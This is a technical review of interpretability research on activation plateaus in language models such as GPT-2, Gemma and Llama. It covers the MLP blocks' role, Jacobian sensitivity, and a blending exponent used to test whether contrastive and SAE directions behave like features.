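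Larger gaps between the patch and readout layers gave sharper plateaus. For the same gap, early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones did. Plateaus still appeared when both layers were late in the model, so no particular stage of the network is essential. Each layer seems to have a similar kind of effect, which weakens with depth. The evidence is a set of plotted curves without a sharpness score, so it doesn't quantify how much more an early layer contributes.

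This dependence makes results from different perturbation layers hard to compare. Heimersheim and Mendel's main experiments in GPT-2 small left eleven layers to act on the patched vector, while Lee and Heimersheim's left six. The dependence also helps explain why the difference between real and random targets vanished when Heimersheim patched the 12th layer in 2024, since only one layer remained. For this reason, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later patched early layers and read out from late ones.

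Other researchers, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, also found that the effect needs several layers. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A single layer responded similarly around real and synthetic activations. Over several layers, a stretch of high sensitivity appeared between pairs of real activations, but not between pairs of synthetic ones.

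The evidence from Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, is more mixed. They took the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on one sentence and replaced them, at various layers, with points from a two-dimensional grid. Activations replaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return toward their usual course. Those replaced at layer 31, the last layer counting from 0, often ended up far from it, as expected with so little of the network left. But activations replaced at layer 0 also recovered poorly, even though they still had the whole network to pass through.

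That does not contradict the result in GPT-2 Large. The grid used only the two directions along which activations varied most across all layers, so each replacement erased nearly all the information specific to the sentence. A model can tolerate a partial move toward another activation even if it cannot recover from losing that information.

### Freezing attention and MLP outputs

Attention and MLP blocks are both nonlinear, and Shinkle explained to a reader that attention, too, could produce plateaus. An attention head uses softmax to turn scores for tokens into weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head attends to two earlier tokens, and the first token's score minus the second's falls steadily from 6 to −6 along the path. The first token's weight is then 99.8% at the start, 95% after a quarter of the path, 50% at the midpoint and 5% after three quarters. The head's output would therefore have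 a plateau at each end.

To separate the effects of the attention and MLP blocks, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one kind at a time. In every layer, they replaced the attention block's output with its average over all points on the path. The attention blocks then added the same vector at every point, so any bend in the curve had to come from the MLPs. They did the same with the MLP blocks, so that only attention could bend the curve.

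Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention changed the curves relatively little. Variation in the MLP outputs is therefore necessary for these plateaus and largely sufficient to produce them.

The run with attention frozen gives stronger evidence than the run with the MLPs frozen. Freezing the MLPs replaces their outputs with an average along the path, which blends what the model computes for two different prompts, so the attention blocks receive vectors that no text would produce. The attention blocks created no plateau under those conditions, but this does not establish what they do in a normal run. The MLPs received similarly unnatural inputs when attention was frozen, and still produced nearly the whole effect.

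It is less clear how far the result extends to other prompts. In a pair like the one about the house, the last token can attend to only a few earlier tokens, and their vectors are the same in both runs. Attention might matter more in a long prompt whose last token determines which name or fact the model has to look up. Repeating the freezing test on such prompts would be an easy way to check this.

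Finlayson and colleagues also write that feedforward layers (MLP blocks) are mainly responsible for the error correction they study. They offer this as an observation and don't describe a comparable freezing test. In some experiments, they removed all the context except a marker for the beginning of the text, so attention had almost nothing to retrieve. One pattern they measured around real activations, in how much the norm grows, looked similar when they restored the context.

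### A model without LayerNorm

The freezing test cannot separate the effect of an MLP from that of the LayerNorm before it, because fixing the MLP's output removes the effects of both. LayerNorm could plausibly contribute to the plateau, since dividing a vector by its standard deviation is nonlinear.

Baroni, Schaeffer, Heimersheim and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, had already made versions of GPT-2 without this division. They replaced the standard deviation, which LayerNorm computes anew for each vector, with a fixed average, leaving an operation that is linear apart from a constant offset. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model beyond repair, so they removed the LayerNorms one at a time and fine-tuned after each removal. GPT-2 Large needed 600 fine-tuning steps in all.

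The resulting model predicts text nearly as well as a control model that kept LayerNorm and received the same amount of fine-tuning. Their losses on held-out OpenWebText were 2.638 and 2.624, respectively.

Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated their basic experiment on the version without LayerNorm and got almost identical curves, with a slight drop in sharpness. They thought the drop might reflect incomplete recovery from the removal, and that more fine-tuning might sharpen the plateaus. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not close the gap in loss, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely, although loss and sharpness need not change together. Measuring plateaus in the control model would show whether the drop comes from removing LayerNorm or just from fine-tuning.

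The experiment shows that GPT-2 Large can have plateaus without LayerNorm. LayerNorm may still contribute to them in the original model because, as Shinkle and Heimersheim note, other parts of the network may have taken over its role during fine-tuning.

They also found a way LayerNorm could contribute to the jump. The norm of the patched vector changes evenly along the path, but the norms in later layers fall near the jump. If the standard deviation fell by 20% along with the norm, dividing by it would make the next block's input 25% more sensitive to the same small change. This would add to the jump in the original model. It can't do so in the modified model, which divides by a constant, so the dip in the norm isn't necessary for a plateau.

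The modified model still had LayerNorm for most of its training. A model trained without LayerNorm from the start might develop plateaus in a different way, or have none.

### Sensitivity along the path

Shinkle and Heimersheim next measured how strongly each MLP responds to small changes at every point on the path. The tool for this is the Jacobian, a table of local sensitivities. An MLP in GPT-2 Large takes in 1,280 numbers and returns 1,280, so its Jacobian J has 1,280 rows and as many columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes. For a small push δ,

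MLP(x + δ) ≈ MLP(x) + Jδ.

Because the MLP is nonlinear, J depends on x. They summarised J in one number, its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Dividing this by √1280 gives the typical (root-mean-square) size of the response to a push of length 1 in a random direction, as long as the linear approximation holds.

They also measured how far the later activations moved between neighbouring points on the path. These steps were largest at the jump, as expected, though the distance ratio alone does not guarantee this.

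The Jacobian norm peaked clearly in the same part of the path. The peaks were broad in early layers and narrower in deeper ones. Shinkle and Heimersheim conclude that plateaus occur where the MLPs are relatively insensitive and jumps occur where they are sensitive.

The sensitivities of successive layers then combine by multiplication. An MLP adds its result to the vector it received, so its effect on a small push is to turn δ into δ + Jδ, or (I + J)δ, where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. If attention is frozen, the effect of n layers is the product

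(I + Jₙ) · … · (I + J₂) · (I + J₁).

At points on the path where every layer stretches distances a little more than elsewhere, the total stretch can be large. The layers' stretch factors multiply fully only if each layer stretches the direction of the perturbation it receives from the previous one, so the norms alone do not determine the total.

An invented example makes the process easier to follow. Let x be a point's position between the two prompts, with 0 at the first and 1 at the second, and suppose that every layer changes it by the same rule:

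f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

This rule leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other point toward the nearer end. Its slope is 1.5 at the midpoint and 0 at both ends. The table tracks four starting positions through four layers.

| Layers applied | From 0.25 | From 0.40 | From 0.45 | From 0.50 | Slope at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
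| 2 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 5.1 |

One layer bends the line only slightly. After four layers, the points that started between 0.40 and 0.60 spread across 0.10 to 0.90, and the rest cluster near the two ends. After n layers, the slope at the midpoint is 1.5^n.

This illustration does not estimate the size of the effect in GPT-2. A slope of 1.5 at each of 35 layers would give a total slope of more than a million. A total slope of 10, roughly where the sharpest pairs in Qwen2-0.5B began, would need an average slope of about 1.07 per layer across the same number of layers. The rule also makes the plateaus perfectly flat, whereas the late-layer distance in GPT-2 small rises gently before the jump.

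The example accounts for the three experiments on layers. More layers between the patch and the readout apply the rule more times. Patching at a later layer makes the points evenly spaced again and leaves fewer layers to apply the rule. Early layers would sharpen the curve more if their version of the rule were steeper in the middle.

It also explains the narrower Jacobian peaks in deeper layers. Once most points have gathered near the ends, only a small part of the original path still passes through the sensitive zone. A deep layer with the same rule as an early one would therefore have a narrower peak when plotted along that path. Shinkle and Heimersheim note this effect, which means the narrowing is not evidence that deeper MLPs draw finer distinctions.

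In any smooth network, the product of the layers' Jacobians determines how the output responds to a small change in the patch, so that product has to be small along a plateau and large at the jump. The informative findings are that the MLPs themselves become more sensitive at the jump, and that this happens across many layers at roughly the same place on the path.

The Frobenius norm is a weakness here because it gives all 1,280 directions equal weight, while the activation moves in only one direction at a time. Isotropic directions have much less effect on GPT-2 small than directions that follow the variation of real activations, so an average over all directions could misrepresent sensitivity in the direction the activation moves. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of the step, which would measure sensitivity along the path.

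In an analysis of Jacobians, *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) found that both attention and feedforward blocks amplify small perturbations in a trained language model, while normalisation and residual connections counteract the amplification. This need not contradict the GPT-2 Large results on components, because a plateau depends on how much sensitivity varies along a path, which a component's average sensitivity does not determine. Attention could amplify perturbations by a similar amount everywhere and leave the curve straight. LayerNorm could damp them in general but damp them less where the norm dips.

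### Neurons that switch sign

The neurons in GPT-2's MLPs use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. As with the gates in Qwen2, the sign of a neuron's output roughly indicates whether the neuron is on or off. Each time a neuron switches, the activation crosses something like the boundary of a polytope.

Shinkle and Heimersheim had reason to expect more switches at the jump because Humayun and colleagues had found that the switching boundaries of neurons in trained classifiers cluster along the boundaries between classes. If jumps in a language model separate categories similar to these classes, switching boundaries should cluster at the jumps too.

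At each step along the path, they counted the neurons in each layer whose sign had changed since the previous step. They divided this count by the distance the MLP's input had moved, because an input that moves farther will cross more of the boundaries where neurons change sign, even if those boundaries are evenly spaced. Janiak and colleagues had compared only the two ends of each path.

In these examples, the density of switches rose moderately at the jump, fairly consistently across layers. It didn't rise elsewhere on the path or in the pair without a plateau. Because density is the number of switches divided by distance, the rise can't be explained simply by a larger distance covered at the jump.

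It is less clear how much of the jump the switching explains. In a ReLU network, sensitivity can change only when a neuron switches, because the Jacobian is constant between switches. But a switch can lower the sensitivity as well as raise it, depending on the neuron's weights and whether it turns on or off, so a dense band of switches could leave the Jacobian's norm unchanged. GPT-2 Large uses GELU, whose slope changes gradually, so a neuron can also become more sensitive without changing sign. Shinkle and Heimersheim propose repeating the count in Meta's OPT models, whose MLPs use ReLU.

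### Why the sensitive zones lie between real activations

The Jacobian account describes how a plateau forms, but not why training makes the MLPs less sensitive around real activations than between them. A network could multiply its sensitivities in the same way and still be most sensitive at a real activation.

The thesis proposal *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) tries to explain plateaus partly through continuity. If a layer is continuous, then for any ball around its output for a given activation, there is a ball of inputs around that activation that the layer maps inside it. Applying this to each layer in turn gives a region around the original activation where every point produces an output close to the original one. Nonaka thinks this fits the finding that more layers produce sharper plateaus. He adds that the argument also holds for a network with random weights,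 and plans to study the role of training separately.

Continuity guarantees that such a region exists but does not determine its size. If every layer doubled all distances, the region that led to a given ball of outputs would halve in radius with each added layer, and the curve between two activations would stay straight at any depth. In OLMo, the curves were close to straight before training, so the uneven sensitivity has to come largely from what the model learns.

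Small classifiers suggest a more promising possible explanation. In *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a network with three hidden layers of eight neurons to classify points by which side of a wavy line they were on. After training, all three layers magnified distances near the line, and the contrast with the rest of the space was sharper in later layers. Next-token prediction is also classification, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. Training on it might stretch the space between activations that lead to different continuations and leave it compressed around activations that lead to the same one.

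This would fit the straight curves for some prompt pairs and does not require superposition or the correction of interference between features, but it is an analogy with a very small network. An MLP that suppresses weak feature activity below a threshold could also have a low Jacobian around real activations and a high one between them, so these measurements do not distinguish between the two explanations.

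The evidence is also limited because both ends of every path are real activations. Measuring the MLP Jacobians around real activations and matched random ones would test whether low sensitivity explains why only the real ones have plateaus. If the Jacobian norm were low around both, something else would have to explain the difference, such as the particular directions to which each layer responds.

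This evidence comes from a few example pairs in one model released in 2019. The pairs differ in a single token, and Shinkle and Heimersheim focused on pairs with a clear plateau. The Llama, OLMo and Qwen results of Finlayson and colleagues make it more likely that the dependence on several layers holds in other models. The results of the freezing test and the finding that the plateau doesn't need LayerNorm have less support outside GPT-2 Large. Repeating both experiments on a thousand random pairs, as Janiak and colleagues did when measuring slopes, would show how often the MLPs account for the jump and whether attention ever does.

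## Single-concept directions and their mixtures in newer models

The experiments in GPT-2 Large traced the plateau to MLP blocks acting over many layers, but did not show whether those blocks treat a model's features differently from other directions. If the interference argument behind the July 2024 experiments is right, they do. Testing this requires good candidates for features, and the only candidates in the work on GPT-2 small were SAE latents and differences between whole activations. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used directions that each represent one concept.

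A contrastive direction comes from matched prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Researchers average the activations for each set of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Whatever the two sets share tends to cancel, which leaves mainly the concept. These directions are often used for steering, because adding one to the residual stream as a model generates text can push the text toward the concept. This makes them plausible candidates for features, but it does not prove that the model computes with them.

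### Leaving the plateau along one concept

In March 2026, Ferreira da Silva posted preliminary results from Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. He used three contrastive directions, each built from thirty matched prompts per side: English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. He took ten new prompts from one side and rotated the last token's activation toward the other side, keeping its norm constant. He patched at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers for which he had SAEs. He measured the response as the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer.

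For comparison, he rotated the same activations along differences between the activations of unrelated web texts. These differences are real mixtures and a much stronger baseline than isotropic noise. He also rotated them along the ten SAE latents most active on each prompt.

The plateau ended at much smaller angles along the contrastive directions than along the unrelated differences. The published curves cover all three concepts in Gemma and the change from English to Mandarin in the other two models. In most cases, SAE latents behaved like the unrelated differences. The results changed little when the latents were chosen at random from the dictionary or from those active on the opposite class, such as Mandarin latents for an English prompt.

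For the English-to-Mandarin case in Gemma, the gap between contrastive and other directions remained when the direction was added in straight steps instead of by rotation, and when the response was measured by KL divergence or cosine distance. Patching at layer 8 instead of layer 2 weakened the plateaus, as the results from GPT-2 Large would suggest, but the gap was still clear.

In Qwen, Ferreira da Silva found that the output text also began to change at about the angle where the plateau ended and the response rose above zero. The share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80%, at a rotation of roughly 20°, close to the peak of the response curve.

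Lee and Heimersheim had found in GPT-2 small that subtracting the base activation makes a perturbation more disruptive, which could explain some of the contrastive directions' advantage. Moving an English prompt toward Mandarin adds Mandarin and removes English, so it partly subtracts the base activation, whereas the difference between two unrelated texts does not specifically do so. A fairer test would start from prompts unrelated to the concept.

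### Blending two directions

In the June 2026 paper, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim start from such prompts and also test whether the model is more sensitive to a candidate direction than to its blends with another candidate. They make this comparison because a model can be sensitive to a direction for many reasons. If later layers suppress weak activity in each feature separately, they should suppress a push more easily when it is split between two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this prediction feature-specific error correction.

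They took 30 base activations from the last tokens of five-token web texts, rotated them at layer 2 and computed the median response at each angle. The plateau-breaking angle for a direction is where this median crosses the threshold for its pair.

One example uses the directions for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B. The curves have plateaus, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception. At every angle, the concept directions had more effect than isotropic random directions for at least 63% of the base activations. Random directions had at least as much effect for the remainder, which was up to 37%.

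To blend two directions, they first make both perpendicular to the base activation and to each other. With d₁ and d₂ for the resulting unit vectors, the blend is

d(φ) = cos(φ) · d₁ + sin(φ) · d₂

where φ = 0° gives the first direction alone, φ = 90° the second alone, and φ = 45° an even blend. Every blend has length 1, so any difference in the plateau-breaking angle comes from the direction.

The researchers had 33 contrastive directions, of which 14 were for concepts such as tense, honesty and wealth, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. These form 528 pairs. Making two similar directions perpendicular would distort them, so the researchers kept only the 318 pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1. In these pairs, the adjusted direction is still more than 99% aligned with the original.

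Steering with the blends also produces interpretable text. Given the prompt "The other day I met someone who", Gemma wrote about a person too poor to buy food when steered with the poverty direction, a woman's earrings when steered with the female direction, and a homeless woman when steered with a blend of the two. The paper acknowledges that interpretable steering does not establish that either direction is a feature.

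### The exponent p

To summarise how sensitivity changes with the blend, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a perturbation v as

R(v) = F( w₁|f₁ · v|^p + w₂|f₂ · v|^p + … )

Each f is a direction to which the model may be especially sensitive, and its weight w sets how sensitive the model is to it. The function F turns the sum into a response. The higher the exponent p, the more the largest contribution dominates the sum.

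For a blend of two directions, the other terms drop out if the perturbation has little overlap with them. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches a fixed value. Write α₁ and α₂ for the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions alone, and α for that of the blend. Then

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

This curve is a superellipse. When each axis is scaled by its own plateau-breaking angle, the curve is a circle at p = 2. As p rises, it bulges outward between the axes and approaches a square. The square corresponds to independent thresholds, where the response occurs only if the push along one of the two directions is large enough by itself. The researchers measure the plateau-breaking angle at many values of φ and choose the p that fits best.

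The formula also gives the size of the effect. If both directions are equally sensitive, an even blend has cos φ = sin φ = 1/√2, so

2 · (sin α / (√2 · sin α₁))^p = 1, and therefore sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

The wealth and gender pair has a fitted p of 2.40, which would mean that an even blend has to go about 6% further than either direction alone to break the plateau. If each direction broke it at 20°, the blend would break it at just over 21°. The extra distance is 12% at p = 3 and 41% when the two thresholds are fully independent.

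At p = 2 with equal weights, a blend has no penalty, because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 makes its sum the same as a pure direction's. If the weights differ, the blend's sensitivity lies between those of the directions it combines. In both cases the sum is a quadratic form, which one can rewrite in terms of other sets of directions without changing any response, so the responses would not single out the original set.

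A quadratic form also has at most as many independent sensitivities as the residual stream has dimensions, so it cannot single out more features than that. Even without superposition, it cannot make every feature more sensitive than every blend. For example, if three perpendicular features have weights of 4, 4 and 1, an equal blend of the two strong features scores 4, while the weak feature alone scores 1.

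The exponent p is separate from the plateau. F can be any increasing function, including one that stays flat and then jumps, and it affects only where the threshold lies. A model could have long plateaus and still have a round boundary, with p = 2. The June paper measures the shape of the plateau's edge, so its result does not depend on what causes the plateau, even if KL divergence creates the step shape on its own.

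An exponent of 2.4 is far from the sharp rounding that Hänni and colleagues proposed. If the formula extends to more directions, an even blend of 100 equally sensitive features would have to move 100^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a single feature. That is about 1.5 times as far at p = 2.4, but it would be 10 times as far if every feature had its own threshold.

### Which directions have an exponent above 2

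Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared six types of direction in Gemma. The last column below gives the extra distance for an even blend of two equally sensitive directions, calculated from the mean exponent.

| Direction | Construction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Mean difference between matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 6% |
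| SAE latents | The 33 most active latents on a sample of web texts | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | Search for the direction with the largest later effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random difference | Average of 30 differences between unrelated real activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | under 1% |
| PCA | Directions along which real activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | under 1% |
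| Isotropic random | No preferred direction | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | under 1% |

The intervals come from resampling directions instead of pairs, which is the right choice because one unusual direction affects every pair that contains it.

The controls make this result much harder to dismiss than earlier claims of special directions. Averaged differences between unrelated real activations have an exponent p of about 2, so a direction is not privileged just because it is built from real activations and shares their covariance. PCA directions have the greatest variance and also give a p of about 2. High variance therefore cannot explain exponents above 2, although Lee suggested in 2024 that it might be the only reason latents from sparser SAEs have large effects.

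The random differences also show how much the choice of pairs matters. Averaging 30 differences between unrelated texts spreads the perturbation over thousands of features, and the differences share no concept. A contrastive direction also averages at least 30 differences, but its prompts are matched, so every difference contains the same concept.

The random-difference and isotropic controls confirm that the fitting procedure has little bias, but they would probably have given p ≈ 2 whether or not the model corrects errors. Blending two averages of unrelated differences produces another average of unrelated differences, so nothing systematic would make the model less sensitive to the blend than to its ingredients. The same holds exactly for isotropic directions. A harder control would use single differences between unrelated activations. Each contains only a few hundred features, so a blend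 of two would be spread over more features than either.

MELBO (mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors) has nearly the opposite problem. It searches for a direction at the perturbation layer that causes the largest L2 change at a later layer, and it needs no labelled prompts. The search stops where a small turn in any permitted direction would weaken the effect, so it favours directions that are more sensitive than their neighbours. If such peaks in sensitivity exist, one would expect an exponent above 2 whether or not they are features. The MELBO interval also begins at 2.01 and overlaps those of all three controls. Contrastive directions and SAE latents are better evidence because nobody selected them for their effect on later layers.

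The superellipses fit well, with an average misfit of 1.2% for wealth and gender and a median below 2% for every group of pairs. A misfit of that size is small compared with a 6% effect, but not compared with MELBO's 3% effect.

A purely quadratic response can also look like an exponent above 2. Suppose that two equally strong pushes cause late-layer changes that point slightly against each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.11. In an even blend the changes partly cancel, so the blend must go 1/√0.89 ≈ 1.06 times as far as either push alone to leave the plateau, the same 6% increase as at p = 2.4. With a similarity of +0.11, the blend would leave the plateau early. The paper's sweeps cannot separate this effect from a real privilege for pure directions, because they run only from φ = 0° to 90°, where both directions have a positive sign. Reversing one direction in each pair would distinguish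 the two, since the cancellation would become reinforcement but a real privilege would remain.

Cancellation probably does not explain the average of 2.42. For concepts such as gender, the sign of the direction is a convention, so cancellation and reinforcement should be about equally common. The language directions all have English on one side, so their effects should be more likely to reinforce each other. But cancellation could explain some of the spread between pairs.

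### SAE latents in March and June

The March result that SAE latents looked ordinary is compatible with the June result that they looked privileged. The March experiment measured how soon a direction breaks the plateau, while the exponent p measures how a blend compares with the directions in it. Suppose two contrastive directions each break the plateau at 20° and two SAE latents each break it at 40°. An even blend of the contrastive directions would break it at 21.3° with p = 2.42, and an even blend of the latents would break it at 42.1° with p = 2.28. The model is far less sensitive to the latents, but each latent still breaks the plateau at a smaller angle than their blend does.

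The latents also differed between March and June. In March, most of them were already active on the prompt, and the perturbation strengthened them. A mechanism that rounds feature strengths would hardly respond to this strengthening, although inactive latents did no better. In June, the researchers chose the 33 latents that were most active across 10,000 web texts and applied them to unrelated prompts. These are a small and unusual selection from the about 16,000 latents of one SAE at one layer of Gemma.

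So the June result supports the claim that Gemma's later layers treat some prominent SAE latents differently from blends of them, and that matching the variance of real activations does not produce this effect. It does not establish the broader claim that SAEs recover the model's features, because most of the dictionary is untested and the March result suggests that a push along a typical latent is no more disruptive than a push in an arbitrary direction.

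### Other models, settings and rotated directions

The contrastive result holds in all six models that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested. Three are the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models from March, and the others are Yi-1.5-9B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The researchers also varied one part of the set-up at a time:

- They patched at layers 5, 10 and 20, and at other token positions.
- They read out the response at layers 30 and 35 instead of layer 40.
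- They replaced L2 distance with cosine distance and with KL divergence.
- They halved and doubled the threshold.
- They added the perturbation in a straight line instead of rotating.
- They took base activations from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and computer code.

Across these checks, the mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63, and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. The straight-line version and the Chinese texts are the most important checks. The first rules out an artefact of rotation, which weakens the base activation as it adds the new direction. The second addresses the concern about subtracting the base, because a direction from English to another language removes nothing obvious from a Chinese prompt.

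The effect of about 6% has been tested broadly, but only by one pair of researchers using one set of prompts and one fitting procedure. The SAE result has been tested only in Gemma.

They also turned the direction for each of 40 contrastive pairs step by step toward a random one, refitting the exponent along the way. The median fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0, which is roughly the value that fully random directions have to give. The steady decline is more informative than the endpoint because it ties the exponent to the concept directions themselves and not to some accident of how the pairs were built. But like the map of nearby directions in GPT-2 small, the test only covers routes toward random directions. Turning toward a related concept might raise the exponent.

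### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers tried their method on a small denoising network designed by Dmitry Vaintrob. Its input has one coordinate per feature. Two features are on with strength 1, the rest are off, and every coordinate has random noise added. The network must output the input without the noise, using only 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features.

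It computes

y = c₂ · Eᵀ tanh³(c₁ · E x)

where x is the input and E is a fixed random matrix with entries of 0, +1 and −1. The researchers fitted only the two numbers c₁ and c₂, plus the share of nonzero entries in E. The cube does the denoising, because it shrinks weak signals far more than strong ones: halving a small input to a neuron cuts its output to an eighth.

Pairs of true features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, with the highest values in the network with the most features per neuron. In one example with 8,192 features, single features broke the plateau at strengths of about 4.1 to 4.3, while an even blend broke it at 4.70 and random directions at 5.93. The exponent fell toward 2 as the researchers turned the directions away from the true features.

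The exponent fell quickly as directions moved away from the true features. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8, it was only 2.3 to 2.6, roughly the range in the language models. The researchers therefore think that 2.3, the median for contrastive directions, is probably a lower bound, and that Gemma's real features could have a much higher exponent, which imperfect contrastive directions underestimate.

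A calculation with the figures used earlier for GPT-2 small supports the same conclusion. The fit assumes that a push along one feature has a negligible effect on all the others. With 20,000 equally weighted features in 768 dimensions and a p of 2.4, the feature itself contributes 1 to the sum in the response model, while interference on the rest contributes about 8. Blending two features would then make little difference, and the fitted exponent would be about 2.04. At p = 4, the interference adds only 0.1. If a model has that many equally important features, a fitted exponent of 2.4 therefore requires a higher true exponent. However, a small number of features with large weights could also produce a fitted exponent of 2.4 without superposition.

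The toy network shows that the method can detect feature-specific error correction when someone has built it in. The network is weak evidence about language models, as the researchers agree, because it has two layers, on/off features and an unusual activation function. Its plateau also ends at about four times the strength of an active feature, so the test uses inputs well outside the range the network was fitted to.

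### Learned robustness and the data manifold

An exponent above 2 is what feature-specific error correction predicts, but other mechanisms could produce it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two alternatives.

One explanation is that plateaus reflect a general robustness that training produces, with broad basins around real activations. This is close to Chan's objection to the first experiments. Finlayson and colleagues have since found such basins along a contrastive direction. In Llama, they rotated activations between English and Chinese and measured how much the later layers stretched the distances between neighbouring points. They found two areas of low stretching, separated by a barrier. The next token was English in one and Chinese in the other. This fits the March result well, since a contrastive direction would reach the neighbouring basin within a short distance, while most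 random directions would not lead to any particular basin.

Whether basins also explain the June result depends on their shape. A round basin would give p = 2. But if a basin has flat walls, each facing a different alternative, the shortest way out is straight through a wall, and a path aimed between two walls is longer. This would give an exponent above 2 for directions that point at the walls. A model with such basins need not have more features than dimensions or any interference to correct. The exponent is, however, evidence against the purely linear version of Chan's account, in which the model reads certain directions but has no thresholds, because linear reading gives p = 2.

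The other possibility is that real activations lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. If later layers move activations that are slightly off this surface back toward it, a random push will mostly disappear, because nearly all of it points away from the surface. A contrastive push changes the activation in a way that real text also does, so more of it remains. The model could then correct errors even if its features were not fixed directions throughout its activation space.

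The manifold explanation fits the March result well but fits the blends less well. A smooth surface is nearly flat close to any point, so a blend of two directions that run along it also runs along it. The model should then tolerate the pure directions at least as well as the blends. The explanation works better for concepts that rarely combine, such as Arabic and Haskell, because blending them leads to a region with few real activations. Wealth and gender often combine in ordinary sentences, yet their exponent is 2.40, close to the overall mean. One pair is not enough evidence to settle the question, but sorting the 318 existing pairs by how often their concepts occur together would be an easy test.

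### Searching for features by their exponent

If features have high exponents, one might find new ones by searching for directions with the highest p, without labels or an SAE. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this and tentatively concluded that it does not work, because they found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They now regard p > 2 as necessary for a feature but not sufficient. They have not published the details of these preliminary experiments, so it is unclear how the directions behaved.

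A related search in GPT-2 small had a similar outcome. *In search of natural features*, posted in August 2026, scores a direction by how much more strongly an MLP block amplifies it when the activation's component along it is large than when that component is small. If the block were linear, every direction would score zero. SAE latents scored higher than real activations, and random vectors scored about zero, which agrees with the June ranking. But searches for the highest-scoring directions, started from more than 100,000 tokens, found only four, which were related to the word "the", whitespace, the middles of words, and abstract nouns.

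None of these is much like a typical SAE latent, and SAE latents are not even approximate peaks of the score. The post concludes that the top directions mostly do not behave like features in the usual sense, and warns that they may largely reflect the directions of greatest variance. It also applies the two-direction test to high-scoring pairs in GPT2-XL, where the boundaries were far from circular and some curved inward. A superellipse with an exponent above 2 never curves inward, so this does not replicate the June result, and a single exponent would describe such boundaries poorly.

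Ferreira da Silva also applied the method to J-lens, a technique from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token in the vocabulary. He used Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, and patched at layer 36. Across 100 pairs of Chinese words, the J-lens directions were not privileged over their blends, whereas contrastive directions in the same model were. English words were harder to test because only one pair had directions different enough to meet the usual limit on cosine similarity. Since J-lens otherwise seems to work well, he lowered his confidence both in J-lens and in the exponent as a test for features.

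## Interpolation and perturbation results from other research groups

A search found no direct replication of the plateau experiments by independent researchers, and no failed replication. The only published critique it found was Chan's 2024 comment, and Chan had already co-written a paper with Mendel. Several other groups have changed activations in other ways, and some of their results bear on plateaus.

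### Who ran the plateau experiments

Heimersheim is an author of all the main plateau papers, and the ones on synthetic activations and stable regions share most of their authors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe plateaus as a known phenomenon in 2026, citing two works, both Heimersheim's.

This is no reason to distrust the measurements. The group has worked with several model families and undermined one of its own main results when it found a flaw in the random baseline. But collaborators tend to share choices, such as patching an early layer and reading out a late one, and an outsider might have chosen differently. A replication in GPT-2 small would be easy. In 2025, Heimersheim uploaded notebooks that approximately reproduce the results he and Mendel had reported, though he recommends his newer code.

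The best independent support comes from Finlayson and colleagues, whose own measure also gave low sensitivity around real activations and higher sensitivity between them.

### Blending two words

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to a plateau experiment, though that was not their aim. They tested six models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In a question such as "Are apples red?", they replaced the embedding of "apples" (the learned vector that enters the first layer) with a blend of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". As the blend shifted toward bananas, Llama 3's answer moved smoothly from yes to no.

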